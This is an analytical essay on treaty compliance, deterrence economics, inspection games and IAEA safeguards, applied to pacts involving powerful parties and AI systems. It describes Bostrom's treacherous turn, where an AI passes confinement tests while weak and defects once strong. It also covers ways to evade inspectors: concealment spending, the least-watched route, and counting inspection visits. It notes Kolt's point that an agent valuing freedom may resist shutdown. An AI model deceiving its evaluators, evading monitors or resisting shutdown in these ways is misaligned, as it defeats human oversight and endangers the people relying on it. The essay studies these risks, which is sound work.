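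They also give examples of deliberate cheating. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, Japan systematically and often secretly broke the limits on warships, and one of its cruisers was 20 per cent larger than announced. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. Ambiguity and incapacity do not easily explain why a navy would build a ship too large and then understate its size.

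The two schools explain some of the same cases differently. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but this worked poorly because nobody could easily watch the captains. In 1978 they began to require separate ballast tanks on new tankers, and compliance rose to nearly 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that shipping authorities could easily check for the tanks, while Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost to its operator of about $20,000 a day. Both features probably mattered, and both depended on tankers having to enter port.

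Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, is a difficult case for the managerial school. In 1993 Chayes and Chayes judged that, apart from the Krasnoyarsk radar, all the violations the American government accused the Soviet Union of every year were contestable. But those accusations had included an offensive biological weapons programme, which the Russian government had admitted to in 1992. The case shows that a wilful violation can pass for an honest dispute, though it doesn't refute their view that wilful violations are infrequent.

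A low rate of wilful violation is acceptable for many treaties. Chayes and Chayes compare them to speed limits, which work tolerably well even though many drivers exceed them by ten miles an hour. They expect people to demand stricter compliance with security treaties, and think that an especially flagrant violation by a major power might cause a whole treaty regime to collapse.

A pact of mutual preservation has much less room for error, since one decisive violation could end it. If a hundred parties sign and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being in bad faith, the chance that at least one is in bad faith is 63 per cent.

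The managerial approach would still help such a pact. Clear definitions, technical help and several chances to explain itself leave a party with fewer innocent excuses, so its remaining breaches are more likely to be deliberate.

The argument about depth is more worrying. An agreement that requires a very strong party to leave the others alone is deep, because that party gives up everything it could have taken from them. The others could therefore learn little about whether it will keep this agreement from its good record under undemanding ones. Downs and colleagues would prescribe a heavier punishment, but that doesn't help if nobody can inflict it.

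### What ten clean years are worth

How much should a clean record reassure us about one party? That depends on whether a party in bad faith would have behaved differently.

Suppose we initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that a party has accepted an agreement in bad faith. A good-faith party has a 2 per cent chance each year of breaking the rules through an accident or a misreading. A bad-faith party avoids attention while it waits to become stronger, so it commits no breaches during that time.

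Imagine a thousand such parties, 200 in bad faith and 800 in good faith. After ten years, all 200 bad-faith parties have clean records. Each good-faith party has a chance of 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 per cent, of a clean record, so about 654 of them have one. Of the 854 parties with clean records, 200 are in bad faith, which is about 23 per cent. As a formula:

P(bad faith | ten clean years) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 0.23

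Ten years of perfect behaviour have made bad faith slightly more likely. After fifty years its probability would be 41 per cent. We shouldn't make too much of this increase, because it comes from assuming that a waiting party never has an accident. If it had accidents as often as everyone else, the probability would stay at its initial 20 per cent. Either way, the clean record gives us no reason to trust the party more than we did at the start.

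The record would be more reassuring if the party had had chances to profit from a breach. If each bad-faith party had a 10 per cent chance each year of finding an opportunity worth taking, and always took it, only about 35 per cent of them would have clean records after ten years. The probability that a party with a clean record is in bad faith would then fall to about 10 per cent.

To judge a party's record, we should ask how often it has passed up a breach that would have benefited it. A cashier who has stolen nothing in a month alone with a till that nobody counts has given us more evidence of honesty than one who has stolen nothing in ten years under a camera. Even this kind of evidence can mislead us, because a party may pass up small gains to keep the trust it needs for a much larger one.

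### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same argument about AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). In what he called the treacherous turn, an AI system whose goals conflict with ours cooperates while it is weak, because we would otherwise modify it or shut it down. Once it is too strong for us to stop, it acts on the goals it had all along.

Bostrom criticises a natural safety test for AI systems, which is to confine a system, watch how it behaves and release it if it behaves well. An unfriendly system that understood its situation would pass this test, just as a friendly one would. He imagines a long period in which AI systems cause fewer accidents as they become more intelligent. Engineers and regulators would reasonably conclude that intelligence makes AI systems safer, and they would be right until a system became intelligent enough to hide its aims and wait.

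In another version, the system hides nothing. Bostrom describes an AI system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only in ordinary ways that the sponsor likes. Later it becomes able to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal far more reliably. This resembles a change of mind more than bad faith, although the system's goal has stayed the same. Even a perfect test for deception would have found nothing while the system was weak.

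Bostrom's main version requires the system to become skilled at deception before it gives itself away. We would have a good chance of catching a system that wanted to deceive us but was still clumsy at it, and of learning from the attempt. We can also make thousands of copies of an AI system, which we can't do with a government, and give each one a staged opportunity to cheat. These tests could provide the evidence that the ten clean years lacked, but only if the system could not tell the staged opportunities from real ones.

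### Signals that cost the insincere more

Instead of waiting for the record to grow, the other parties can also ask for a signal of sincerity, an approach economists have studied since the 1970s. A signal separates sincere parties from insincere ones if a sincere party would give up less by sending it than it gains from being trusted, and an insincere party would give up more than it gains.

A signal that requires a large sacrifice does not necessarily show good faith. Suppose that joining an agreement is worth 10 to a sincere party. An insincere party gets the same 10, plus an even chance of later gaining 100 by treachery, so joining is worth 60 to it. If every party must give up something worth 20 to join, the sincere party will stay out and the insincere one will join.

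A signal of good faith is useful only if sending it would interfere with what an insincere party plans to do. Opening a factory to inspectors might take some of an honest vaccine maker's time and reveal a few trade secrets, but it could stop a disguised weapons plant from making weapons. The Soviet government never had to decide whether to accept such inspections, because the biological weapons treaty had no on-site verification. A refusal would have been a reason for suspicion but not proof, because honest governments have secrets too. Chayes and Chayes note that when the Soviet Union agreed to almost unlimited on-site inspection in 1987, the United States backed away from its earlier demand for it.

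A party could also give up the means of breaking the agreement. In the example above, if an insincere party destroyed the weapons it needed to win the prize, the value it gets from joining would fall from 60 to 10. The others would then no longer need to know whether it was sincere, although they could not tell from its joining, since it might still join for the 10.

### Gauthier on visible dispositions

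In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tries to give Hobbes's Foole a better answer by considering what happens when people can partly see whether others are trustworthy. A "straightforward maximiser" always does whatever is best for itself at the time, so it breaks agreements whenever it would gain by doing so. A "constrained maximiser" keeps agreements even when it could gain by breaking them, if it expects the others to keep them and expects to do better than if nobody cooperated. Gauthier argues that constrained maximisers do better overall, because people who can recognise them will cooperate with them and avoid straightforward maximisers.

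This would clearly be right if everyone could see everyone else's disposition, and wrong if nobody could. Gauthier thinks real people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Whether constraint is advantageous then depends on how often people judge correctly.

Let exploiting someone be worth 1, mutual cooperation two-thirds, no cooperation one-third, and being exploited nothing. Half the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, it mistakes the other for a constrained maximiser, and suffers for it, with probability *q*. Everyone else fails to cooperate. On average each type can expect:

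- Constrained: 1/3 + *p*/6 − *q*/6
- Straightforward: 1/3 + *q*/3

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, a constrained maximiser can expect about 0.47 and a straightforward one about 0.37. In this population, the constrained maximiser does better whenever *p* is more than three times *q*. If straightforward maximisers become much better at hiding what they are, so that *q* rises to 0.9, a constrained maximiser can expect 0.33, which is no more than it would get by never cooperating with anyone, while a straightforward maximiser can expect 0.63.

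The situation is worse when one party can judge the others' intentions but they can't judge its intentions. It can exploit those who will keep their word and avoid anyone who might exploit it. It has no reason to become trustworthy, because the others already treat it as if it were. They can protect themselves by refusing to cooperate with anyone whose intentions they can't judge, but then they also turn away some sincere parties. A sincere party in this position would therefore have a strong reason to help the others inspect it.

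Even if the other parties could see a constrained maximiser's disposition perfectly when they made an agreement with it, they could still be wrong to rely on it. A constrained maximiser keeps an agreement only while it expects to do better than it would without cooperation. If it became strong enough to take whatever it wanted, it might no longer expect that, and it could break the agreement without any change in its disposition.

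## When keeping a rule pays: detection, penalty and gain

A party acting in bad faith intends to break a rule once doing so would leave it better off, and economists have a standard way of working out when that is. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, criminals have much the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts. Becker wrote about theft, tax evasion and traffic offences, but the same reasoning applies to a government that has signed a treaty.

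### The condition for a single breach

Let *g* be what a party gains by breaking a rule, *p* the probability that the others detect the breach in time to respond, and *S* everything the party loses if they do. If they make it give back what it took, *S* includes that as well. On average the breach costs the party *p* × *S*, so a party that cares only about consequences complies when

*p* × *S* ≥ *g*

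Suppose a party gains 10 by breaking a rule and loses 40 if caught. A 25 per cent chance of detection makes the expected loss 10, just enough to deter it. If the party learns to hide its violations and the chance falls to 10 per cent, the expected loss falls to 4, and the others would have to raise the penalty to 100 to deter it again.

This calculation treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 as equivalent to a certain loss of 10. A cautious party would find the gamble worse than the certain loss, and a party that likes risk would find it less bad. People with experience of the courts often say that the certainty of conviction deters offenders more than the severity of the sentence. In Becker's model, this would mean that offenders like risk. Against such offenders, a heavy penalty is a poorer substitute for detection than the calculation implies.

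A government can rely on heavy penalties instead of frequent detection only if it can make the penalties as large as it needs to, and against a powerful party it often can't. Raising fines is cheaper than detecting more offences, which requires more police and judges. A fine costs society almost nothing, since somebody else receives what the offender loses. If offenders cared only about *p* × *S*, a government could save money by catching very few of them and fining those few enormous sums. Becker thinks the cost of catching people may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of conviction.

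### Spending to stay hidden

In the simplest version of the theory, the enforcers alone determine the chance of detection. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, assumes that offenders can spend resources to reduce that chance, and finds that the highest possible fine is then not always best.

*On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates* (Friehe and Miceli, 2016) uses a version of this model. An offender who spends *x* on concealment faces a total cost of *p*(*x*) × *S* + *x*, the expected penalty plus the cost of concealment. He keeps spending until one more dollar of concealment would reduce the expected penalty by less than a dollar. A heavier penalty therefore makes more concealment worthwhile.

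Suppose the chance of detection is 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the amount the offender spends on hiding the offence. If the penalty is 100, the offender does best to spend 9. The chance of detection is then 10 per cent, and the offence costs 19 in total, counting the expected penalty of 10. If the penalty rises to 400, the offender spends 19, the chance falls to 5 per cent and the total cost is 39. Quadrupling the penalty therefore only about doubles the deterrent.

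An offender who gets four times as much concealment for the same money has a 1/(1 + 4*x*) chance of detection. With a penalty of 100, he spends only 4.75, the chance of detection is 5 per cent, and the total expected cost is 9.75. An offence worth 10 would now be profitable for him, though still not for the less skilful offender.

A heavier penalty can even increase crime. In Friehe and Miceli's model, enforcers also choose how much effort to put into detection. If concealment makes that effort less productive, they may respond to a higher penalty by cutting back, and if they cut back far enough, more people will offend.

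Stanley (1995), in *Radar Detectors, Fixed and Variable Costs of Crime*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering equipment that an offender buys once and uses many times. Imagine a driver with ten trips to make. Speeding is worth 20 to him on each of two urgent trips and 4 on each of the others, and the police catch him on 20 per cent of the trips on which he speeds. If the fine is 50, he speeds only on the urgent trips. A radar detector would cut the chance of a fine to 1 per cent, but it costs 50, which is more than he would gain from it. If the fine rises to 80, the detector becomes worth buying. Once he has it, speeding costs him an average of 0.8 per trip in fines, so he speeds on all ten.

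Biopreparat may have been an outlay of this kind. A nominally civilian organisation is expensive to set up, but once it exists, it can provide cover for another laboratory fairly cheaply.

Governments sometimes try to solve the problem by punishing concealment itself. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other American companies, the US Sentencing Commission effectively doubled the sentence for serious obstruction of justice. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, objects that such penalties discourage people from destroying evidence but give anyone who still destroys it more reason to hide having done so. Punishing that second layer of concealment would raise the same problem again. He thinks investigators often do better to exploit the limits of people's minds and the fragility of conspiracies. That is good advice against executives who must all remember the same false story,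 but it would be less useful against a single agent with an excellent memory and no accomplices.

A party can also reduce *p* without spending anything on concealment, by choosing a violation that is hard to detect. Raskolnikov, in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation*, argues that when several kinds of tax evasion carry the same penalty, many taxpayers choose the kind that the government finds hardest to detect. Suppose that inspectors would catch nine kinds of violation 90 per cent of the time and a tenth kind 5 per cent of the time. The average detection rate is above 80 per cent, but a calculating party that can choose freely among the ten would choose the last and face a 5 per cent chance of being caught.

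### Penalties beyond reach

Lawyers call people "judgment-proof" if they cannot pay what a court might order them to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because it could never lose more than it owns.

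Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, complain that other writers treat offenders who cannot pay the full penalty and offenders who escape detection as the same problem. The difference matters when choosing a remedy. A larger fine can make up for a low probability of detection, provided that the offender can pay it, but it changes nothing if the existing fine would already take everything the offender can lose.

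Lawmakers can sometimes deter more harm with a limited penalty by changing when it applies. Suppose a firm with assets of $30,000 might cause an accident costing $100,000. A $2,000 safety device would cut the chance of an accident from 10 to 5 per cent, preventing an average of $5,000 of damage. Under strict liability, the firm is liable for every accident, so the device saves it only 5 per cent of $30,000, or $1,500, and it won't buy one. Under a negligence rule, the firm is liable only if it was careless. Buying the device then frees it from liability, which saves it 10 per cent of $30,000, or $3,000, so it buys one. Shavell proves that potential offenders who lack the assets to pay for all the harm they might do will often take care under a negligence rule when they wouldn't under strict liability. But a court has to be able to tell whether they took care, and a firm with less than $20,000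 in assets still wouldn't buy this device.

Shavell also considers remedies that do not depend on the offender's own money. The law can require insurance, make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes, regulate safety directly or threaten managers with prison. Each has drawbacks; insurance, for example, can make a firm less careful if the insurer can't see what precautions the firm takes. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, adds that requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets may exclude some that ought to be allowed to operate.

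All these remedies assume that the state can impose them on the firm. Shavell's judgment-proof parties are poor, but a very powerful party can also be judgment-proof if nobody can take its assets. In the compliance condition, *S* includes only the losses that others can actually inflict. A large country might have cities, factories and an army worth trillions of dollars, but if its neighbours' strongest practical response is to cancel a trade agreement, *S* is only the value of that agreement to the country.

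### Larger gains

Capability also increases *g*. In Salib and Goldstein's example of a war over a stock of resources, a side that holds half the stock would lose on average by attacking if its chance of victory were 50 per cent. If that chance rose to 90 per cent, it would gain 22 per cent of the stock on average, even though its preferences and the agreement had stayed the same.

These three effects are easiest to compare by starting from the original example and changing the numbers.

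| Party | *p* | *S* | Expected loss | *g* | What would make it comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original party | 25% | 40 | 10 | 10 | It already complies |
| Better at hiding | 10% | 40 | 4 | 10 | A penalty of 100 |
| Harder to hurt | 25% | 20 | 5 | 10 | A 50% chance of detection |
| Able to gain more | 25% | 40 | 10 | 30 | A 75% chance of detection, or a penalty of 120 |
| All of these | 10% | 20 | 2 | 30 | No chance of detection is enough unless the penalty rises |

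The party in the last row would break the rule even if the others were certain to catch it, because it would gain 30 and lose only 20. Better inspections can deter a party only if the penalty *S* is at least as large as the gain *g*.

### When a breach leaves nobody to punish it

After a decisive violation nobody can respond, so the penalty *S* is zero. The expected penalty, *p* × *S*, is then also zero even if detection is certain (*p* = 1), and any gain makes the violation worthwhile.

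Most attempts at a decisive violation could fail, however, and the others might then still be able to punish the attacker. Let *w* be the chance of success and *G* the gain from it. If the others would certainly notice a failed attempt, the party holds back when

(1 − *w*) × *S* ≥ *w* × *G*

If the gain and the penalty are both 100, the party attacks only if it thinks its chance of success is better than even. Deterring it takes a penalty of 900 if that chance is 90 per cent, and 9,900 if it is 99 per cent. If the others can take at most 40 from it, it attacks once its chance of success exceeds about 29 per cent.

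The others will therefore want to respond to preparations for an attack, while they still can. They might punish the party or remove its ability to attack, which economists call incapacitation. Incapacitation can work on parties that no penalty would deter, but it requires the others to be stronger than the party when they act.

Punishing preparations too heavily can also encourage an attack. Suppose that the others discover a party's preparations and will impose a loss of 40 whether it gives up or attacks and fails. The party then has nothing further to lose by attacking, and even a tiny chance of success makes attacking better than giving up. Now suppose that it would lose only 5 by giving up, but still 40 if an attack failed. An attack with a 20 per cent chance of gaining 100 would be worth 20 − 32 = −12 on average, so the party would rather give up. Giving offenders a reason not to go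 on to something worse is called marginal deterrence. *Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey by Polinsky and Shavell (1998), treats it and incapacitation as separate topics.

### Repeated dealings

Parties to an agreement usually deal with each other many times. The others may not be able to fine a cheat or put it in prison, but they can stop cooperating with it. To see when this is enough, suppose that a party gets

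- *c* in each period while everyone cooperates,
- *d* in a period when it cheats, and
- *m* in each period after the others have caught it and excluded it.

Let δ (delta) be the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a payment of 10 next period is worth 9 now.

Cheating once gives the party an extra *d* − *c* immediately. There is then a probability *p* that it loses *c* − *m* in every later period. The weights on those periods are δ, δ², δ³ and so on, which add up to δ/(1 − δ). The party therefore complies when

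*d* − *c* ≤ δ*p*(*c* − *m*)/(1 − δ)

Suppose that *d* is 10, *c* is 6 and δ is 0.9. Cheating gains the party 4 now, and losing 1 in every later period is equivalent to losing 9 now. If the party would get only 2 per period after exclusion, it would lose 4 per period, equivalent to 36 now, and an 11 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If it would get 5, the equivalent loss is only 9 and the chance of detection must be at least 44 per cent. If it would get 5.6, the loss is 3.6, which is less than the gain from cheating, so even certain detection would not deter it.

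Exclusion only deprives a party of what the others were providing. A village boycott will ruin a shopkeeper who sells only to the village, but it will barely affect one who sells most of his goods by post, however closely his neighbours watch him. Similarly, Salib and Goldstein's hope that trade will keep the peace depends on a large difference between *c* and *m*. That difference would shrink as an AI system learned to make for itself what it used to buy from humans.

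The formula also depends on how long the party expects to need the agreement. If it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance each period that it will outgrow the agreement and stop caring about exclusion, we multiply δ by 0.7, which gives 0.63. Deterring the party that would get 2 per period after exclusion now takes a 59 per cent chance of detection, instead of 11 per cent. All these figures assume that the others will keep up the exclusion, even though they lose from it too.

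Patience normally makes cooperation easier to sustain, because patient parties care more about losing future benefits. A decisive violation, one that defeats the other parties, can reverse this effect. Suppose the winner could then get 8 per period from the resources it had seized, instead of 6 from cooperation. Instead of being punished in later periods, it would gain an extra 2 in each, worth 18 in total when δ is 0.9. If a party is confident of winning, greater patience therefore makes the attack more attractive.

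### Obeying without calculating

Most people don't work out the expected penalty before deciding not to steal. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities were legitimate were more likely to obey the law, even after Tyler accounted for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their own moral views also mattered. Whether they saw the authorities as legitimate depended heavily on whether they thought the police and courts treated people fairly.

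Research on punishment also suggests that calculation only partly explains why people keep rules. In a review cited by Sanchirico, Steven Levitt and Thomas Miles conclude that deterrence explains a substantial part of crime patterns, but far from all. In another review, Paul Robinson and John Darley find no general effect from changing the wording of criminal laws or sentencing policies, but they allow that changes in policing, or having a system of punishment at all, may make a difference.

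These findings are compatible with Becker's theory, because he allows people to differ in their willingness to break the law and expects crime to fall when education makes them more law-abiding. We can add a term *k* for how much a party would dislike breaking the rule even if nobody found out. The party then complies when *p* × *S* + *k* ≥ *g*. With an expected penalty of 4 and a gain of 10, anyone whose *k* is at least 6 will comply. Many people would probably dislike committing murder so much that the expected penalty and the gain hardly matter.

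For a party acting in bad faith, *k* is zero or close to it. Tyler's survey shows at most that such parties may be rare among the residents of an American city, not that conscience would restrain them. Their rarity there offers little reassurance about a pact that one decisive violation could end.

Conscience can still help indirectly if the party in bad faith is an organisation. A government that runs a secret weapons programme needs thousands of people to keep quiet, and some of them may come to think it is wrong. Each such person increases *p*. Pasechnik's defection badly damaged the Soviet programme's secrecy, whatever his reasons for leaving. A government that could replace its scientists with machines that never objected would have fewer potential defectors.

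Legitimacy might also free up inspectors, since they wouldn't need to watch the parties that would comply anyway. But the inspectors would have to know which parties those were, and a party acting in bad faith will try to look like one of them.

### What an AI agent has to lose

The compliance condition assumes that others know what a party would mind losing. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that this holds for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. He examines how individuals and companies control the people who act for them, such as employees and investment advisers, and concludes that incentives, monitoring and enforcement have no simple equivalents for AI agents.

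Incentives usually work because human agents want money. A company can pay its chief executive in shares, so that he gains when the shareholders do. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who point out that robots don't necessarily care about money and will maximise whatever their designers programmed them to maximise. Designers could make an agent care about its own wealth, but it would then have a reason to enrich itself at its user's expense. The agent would have more to lose from a penalty but also more to gain from breaking the rule, so *S* and *g* in the compliance condition may rise together.

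Monitoring human agents is already difficult, because people often hire agents for skills they lack themselves. AI agents are harder to monitor because they act quickly, at scale and unpredictably. Kolt discusses using other AI agents as monitors, which could keep up but might have the same faults as the agents they monitor. He also notes that AI agents have an advantage over human ones, because developers can design them to automatically record their actions in detail. If those records are reliable, *p* could be higher than it is for people.

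Kolt raises much the same doubts about enforcement here as in his later *Superintelligence and Law*, but adds that shutting down an AI agent may be very costly if a business depends on it. Making agents care about penalties could also backfire, because an agent designed to value its freedom might fear prison but would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

Kolt's argument is strongest against copying human penalties without checking whether they would work, but it does not show that AI agents have nothing to lose. An agent trying to run a profitable online shop needs computing power, an internet connection and time. The shop will fail without them, whether or not the agent values them for their own sake. An agent that understood this could weigh their loss when deciding whether to break a rule. Anyone using this penalty would have to know what the agent was trying to achieve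 and have the power to take these things away.

Kolt also says that the usual problem with AI agents is incompetence. He was writing soon after January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could order groceries and book flights through a web browser. A customer service agent that gives wrong information about a company's policies may be facing a question unlike any in its training data. The remedy is to improve the agent, because punishing it would be pointless. But if an agent breaks rules competently and on purpose, making it more capable would make the problem worse.

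Another approach is to penalise the company that built or deployed the agent, since companies do care about money and reputation. This is like making a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes. Shavell thinks this reduces risk only to the extent that the party who pays has assets at stake and can control what the other does. Heavy liability could make an AI company test its agents more carefully before releasing them. Once the company had lost control of an agent, though, the penalty might compensate the victims but would do little to change what the agent did next.

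## How monitoring fails against a party that hides

The compliance condition treats *p*, the chance that others detect a breach in time to respond, as given. In practice, *p* depends on a contest between inspectors with limited time and money and a party that has some idea of where and when they will look. Mathematicians call this an inspection game. The American arms control agency commissioned the first serious studies in the early 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in disarmament, auditing and environmental policy.

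### Why inspectors check at random

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Suppose a ticket costs 3 euros, the fine for travelling without one is 60 euros, and each check costs the operator 1.50 euros. Passengers decide whether to pay without knowing whether an inspector will come. The table shows what each side gains or loses in euros.

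| | Passenger pays | Passenger dodges |
|---|---|---|
| Operator checks | Operator 1.50, passenger −3 | Operator 58.50, passenger −60 |
| Operator doesn't check | Operator 3, passenger −3 | Operator 0, passenger 0 |

The operator has to check passengers at random. Checking everyone would waste money because they would all pay, while nobody would pay if there were no checks. If the operator checked every Monday, passengers would pay on Mondays and dodge the fare for the rest of the week.

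In equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the operator checks 5 per cent of passengers. A 5 per cent chance of a 60-euro fine costs a passenger exactly as much as a ticket. Meanwhile 2.5 per cent of passengers dodge the fare, so that each check brings in an average of 1.50 euros in fines, which is what it costs. In general:

- chance of a check = fare / fine
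- chance of dodging = cost of a check / fine

Some dodging remains, because without it the operator would have no reason to pay for checks. Doubling the fare would double the number of checks but leave dodging at 2.5 per cent. If a check cost only 30 cents, dodging would fall to 0.5 per cent.

The operator could stop all dodging if it could commit to checking slightly more than 5 per cent of passengers, whatever happened. It would earn almost exactly as much as before. But once everyone was paying, it could save money by quietly checking fewer passengers, and those who expected this would start dodging again. A party waiting to break a treaty would similarly benefit if its inspectors found nothing for years and then lost part of their budget.

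In the model, fines just cover the cost of the checks. But in 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. This lowered the dodgers' chance of being caught, even though the inspectors were checking as many people as before.

Avenhaus also describes a version for treaties, in which inspections cost nothing. If the inspections make detection likely enough to meet the compliance condition, cheating can stop completely.

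False alarms complicate this result. If inspections sometimes lead to accusations against innocent states, and inspectors suffer for these mistakes, they would rather not inspect a state they are sure is complying. Avenhaus's remedy is again commitment, in which inspectors credibly announce how sensitive their tests will be and then carry them out even when they expect to find nothing. The tests have to be sensitive enough to deter cheating, which means accepting some false alarms.

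### Counting the visits

A party that can count inspections may learn when it is safe to cheat. Suppose inspectors can make only one visit in two months, and the inspected party gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if caught. If the inspectors always visit in the same month, the party can cheat in the other.

The inspectors should visit in the first month with a probability of one-third. The party can then expect to gain a third whether it cheats immediately or waits to see if the visit comes early. If the inspectors tossed a coin instead, a party that cheated in the first month would break even on average, but it could do better by waiting, because there would be a 50 per cent chance that they had already used their visit.

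*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends this to longer periods with several violations of different value, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft completes a bomb. If the penalty is proportional to the value of the violation, the inspectors' best schedule does not depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, so they can follow it even though they usually wouldn't know that number.

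Von Stengel also finds that if inspectors can commit publicly to their random schedule, the inspected party will comply as long as the inspectors have visits left. Once it has counted the last visit, it can safely cheat. If a treaty gives inspectors a fixed annual quota and they use it up early, the party can therefore cheat safely for the rest of the year. Inspectors would do better to keep it unsure whether another visit is coming.

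### The least-watched route

These models assume that inspectors know where a violation would take place. A state can often break an agreement in several ways, and it can choose the one that inspectors watch least closely. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the chance of detecting a violation is approximately the chance on the route where detection is least likely.

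Suppose a state could break a limit on AI training in three ways: lying about what it did at a declared data centre (which inspectors would detect 90 per cent of the time), secretly using spare chips there (80 per cent), or building a hidden data centre (30 per cent). The state would build the hidden data centre, so the regime as a whole would have a 30 per cent chance of detecting the violation. Raising the detection rate for spare chips to 99 per cent would make no difference to this state, but doubling the rate for hidden data centres would double its risk. Tax evaders reason the same way when they choose the kind of evasion that is hardest to detect.

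Baker and colleagues attach two caveats. One is that the violator may have other reasons to take a riskier route, such as cost. If the penalty for cheating is 20, a hidden data centre with a 30 per cent chance of detection has an expected penalty of 6, while secretly using spare chips, with an 80 per cent chance of detection, has an expected penalty of 16. But if the hidden data centre also costs 12 to build, its total rises to 18, and the state does better to use the spare chips.

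Small violations can also add up. If an agreement forbids undeclared work on more than 1,000 chips, a state might use 600 at a declared site and another 600 at a hidden one. Inspectors who checked each route to a violation only for breaches of at least 1,000 chips could miss both. Baker and colleagues suggest adding a margin, for example by halving the limit for each route.

The rule also assumes that the violator knows how likely each route is to be detected. An outsider might guess wrong, but a government that has hosted inspectors for years can learn a lot about what they check.

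### How much and how soon

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, sets targets for how much missing material its inspectors should detect and how quickly. It measures the amount in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists the current values, which include 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for highly enriched uranium. These values allow for losses during processing and manufacture, so they differ from the critical mass needed for a chain reaction.

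This target can be hard to meet. A plant that processed 800 kg of plutonium a year, and could measure it only to within 1 per cent, might lose 8 kg without its accounts clearly showing that any was missing. A thief could take that much in a year by removing about 150 grams a week.

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the IAEA's timeliness goal is to detect stolen nuclear material within roughly the time a state would need to turn it into weapon parts. The IAEA assumes that the state already has the necessary facilities, has tested its methods and has built the non-nuclear parts of the device. If conversion would take three weeks, inspectors who visit once a year might not discover the theft until long after the state had made the material into a weapon.

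More frequent inspections can also deter violations whose benefits build up gradually. Avenhaus analyses a case in which a state gains more the longer it goes undetected. Suppose that it gains 1 a month and loses 4 when caught. If a thorough inspection takes place once a year, the state can start cheating just after one inspection and have a net gain of 8 by the next. With quarterly inspections it would have a net loss of 1, so it would comply. With a bomb, most of the gain comes when the state finishes it, so an inspection the day after is much less useful than one the day before.

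### Iraq's undeclared sites

The quantity and time targets help inspectors only with material they know to look for. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), the inspectors covered mainly two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together occupied little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but nobody had given the IAEA hard information about it.

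At the time, IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared facilities, largely as a matter of practice, since their legal authority was broader. They looked for undeclared production at the facilities they visited, but they assessed each one separately and did not search for other facilities elsewhere in the country.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council directed the IAEA to find and dismantle Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview* describes how Iraq's first declaration left out uranium enrichment facilities at Al-Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat and research on the weapon itself. Iraq also stripped enrichment equipment from Tuwaitha and Al-Tarmiya and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, denied inspectors access to the places where it had hidden the equipment. It issued a revised declaration in July after a confrontation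 with inspectors at Falluja, but continued to deny that its Al Atheer facility was for developing and producing nuclear weapons.

According to the Washington Institute, the IAEA eventually found nuclear activities at thirty sites, only one of which Iraq had declared as containing nuclear materials. Even perfect inspections of the declared reactors could not have revealed the activity at the other twenty-nine. In terms of the weakest-route rule, the IAEA watched some routes carefully but left another almost unwatched.

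The discoveries after 1991 also show that intrusive inspections can work against a government that is hiding things. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the inspectors had a far broader mandate than any it had accepted voluntarily. An undefeated state would probably have found it easier to refuse. Even with that mandate, the IAEA carried out thirty inspection campaigns between May 1991 and October 1997.

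In 1991 the IAEA began examining how to better detect undeclared material and activities. This led to the Programme 93+2 reform and, in May 1997, to the Additional Protocol, under which a state gives inspectors more information and broader access. The protocol covers all of a country's nuclear fuel cycle activities, including those that do not involve nuclear material. But the protocol is voluntary, as the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung notes, so a state with something to hide can decline to adopt it.

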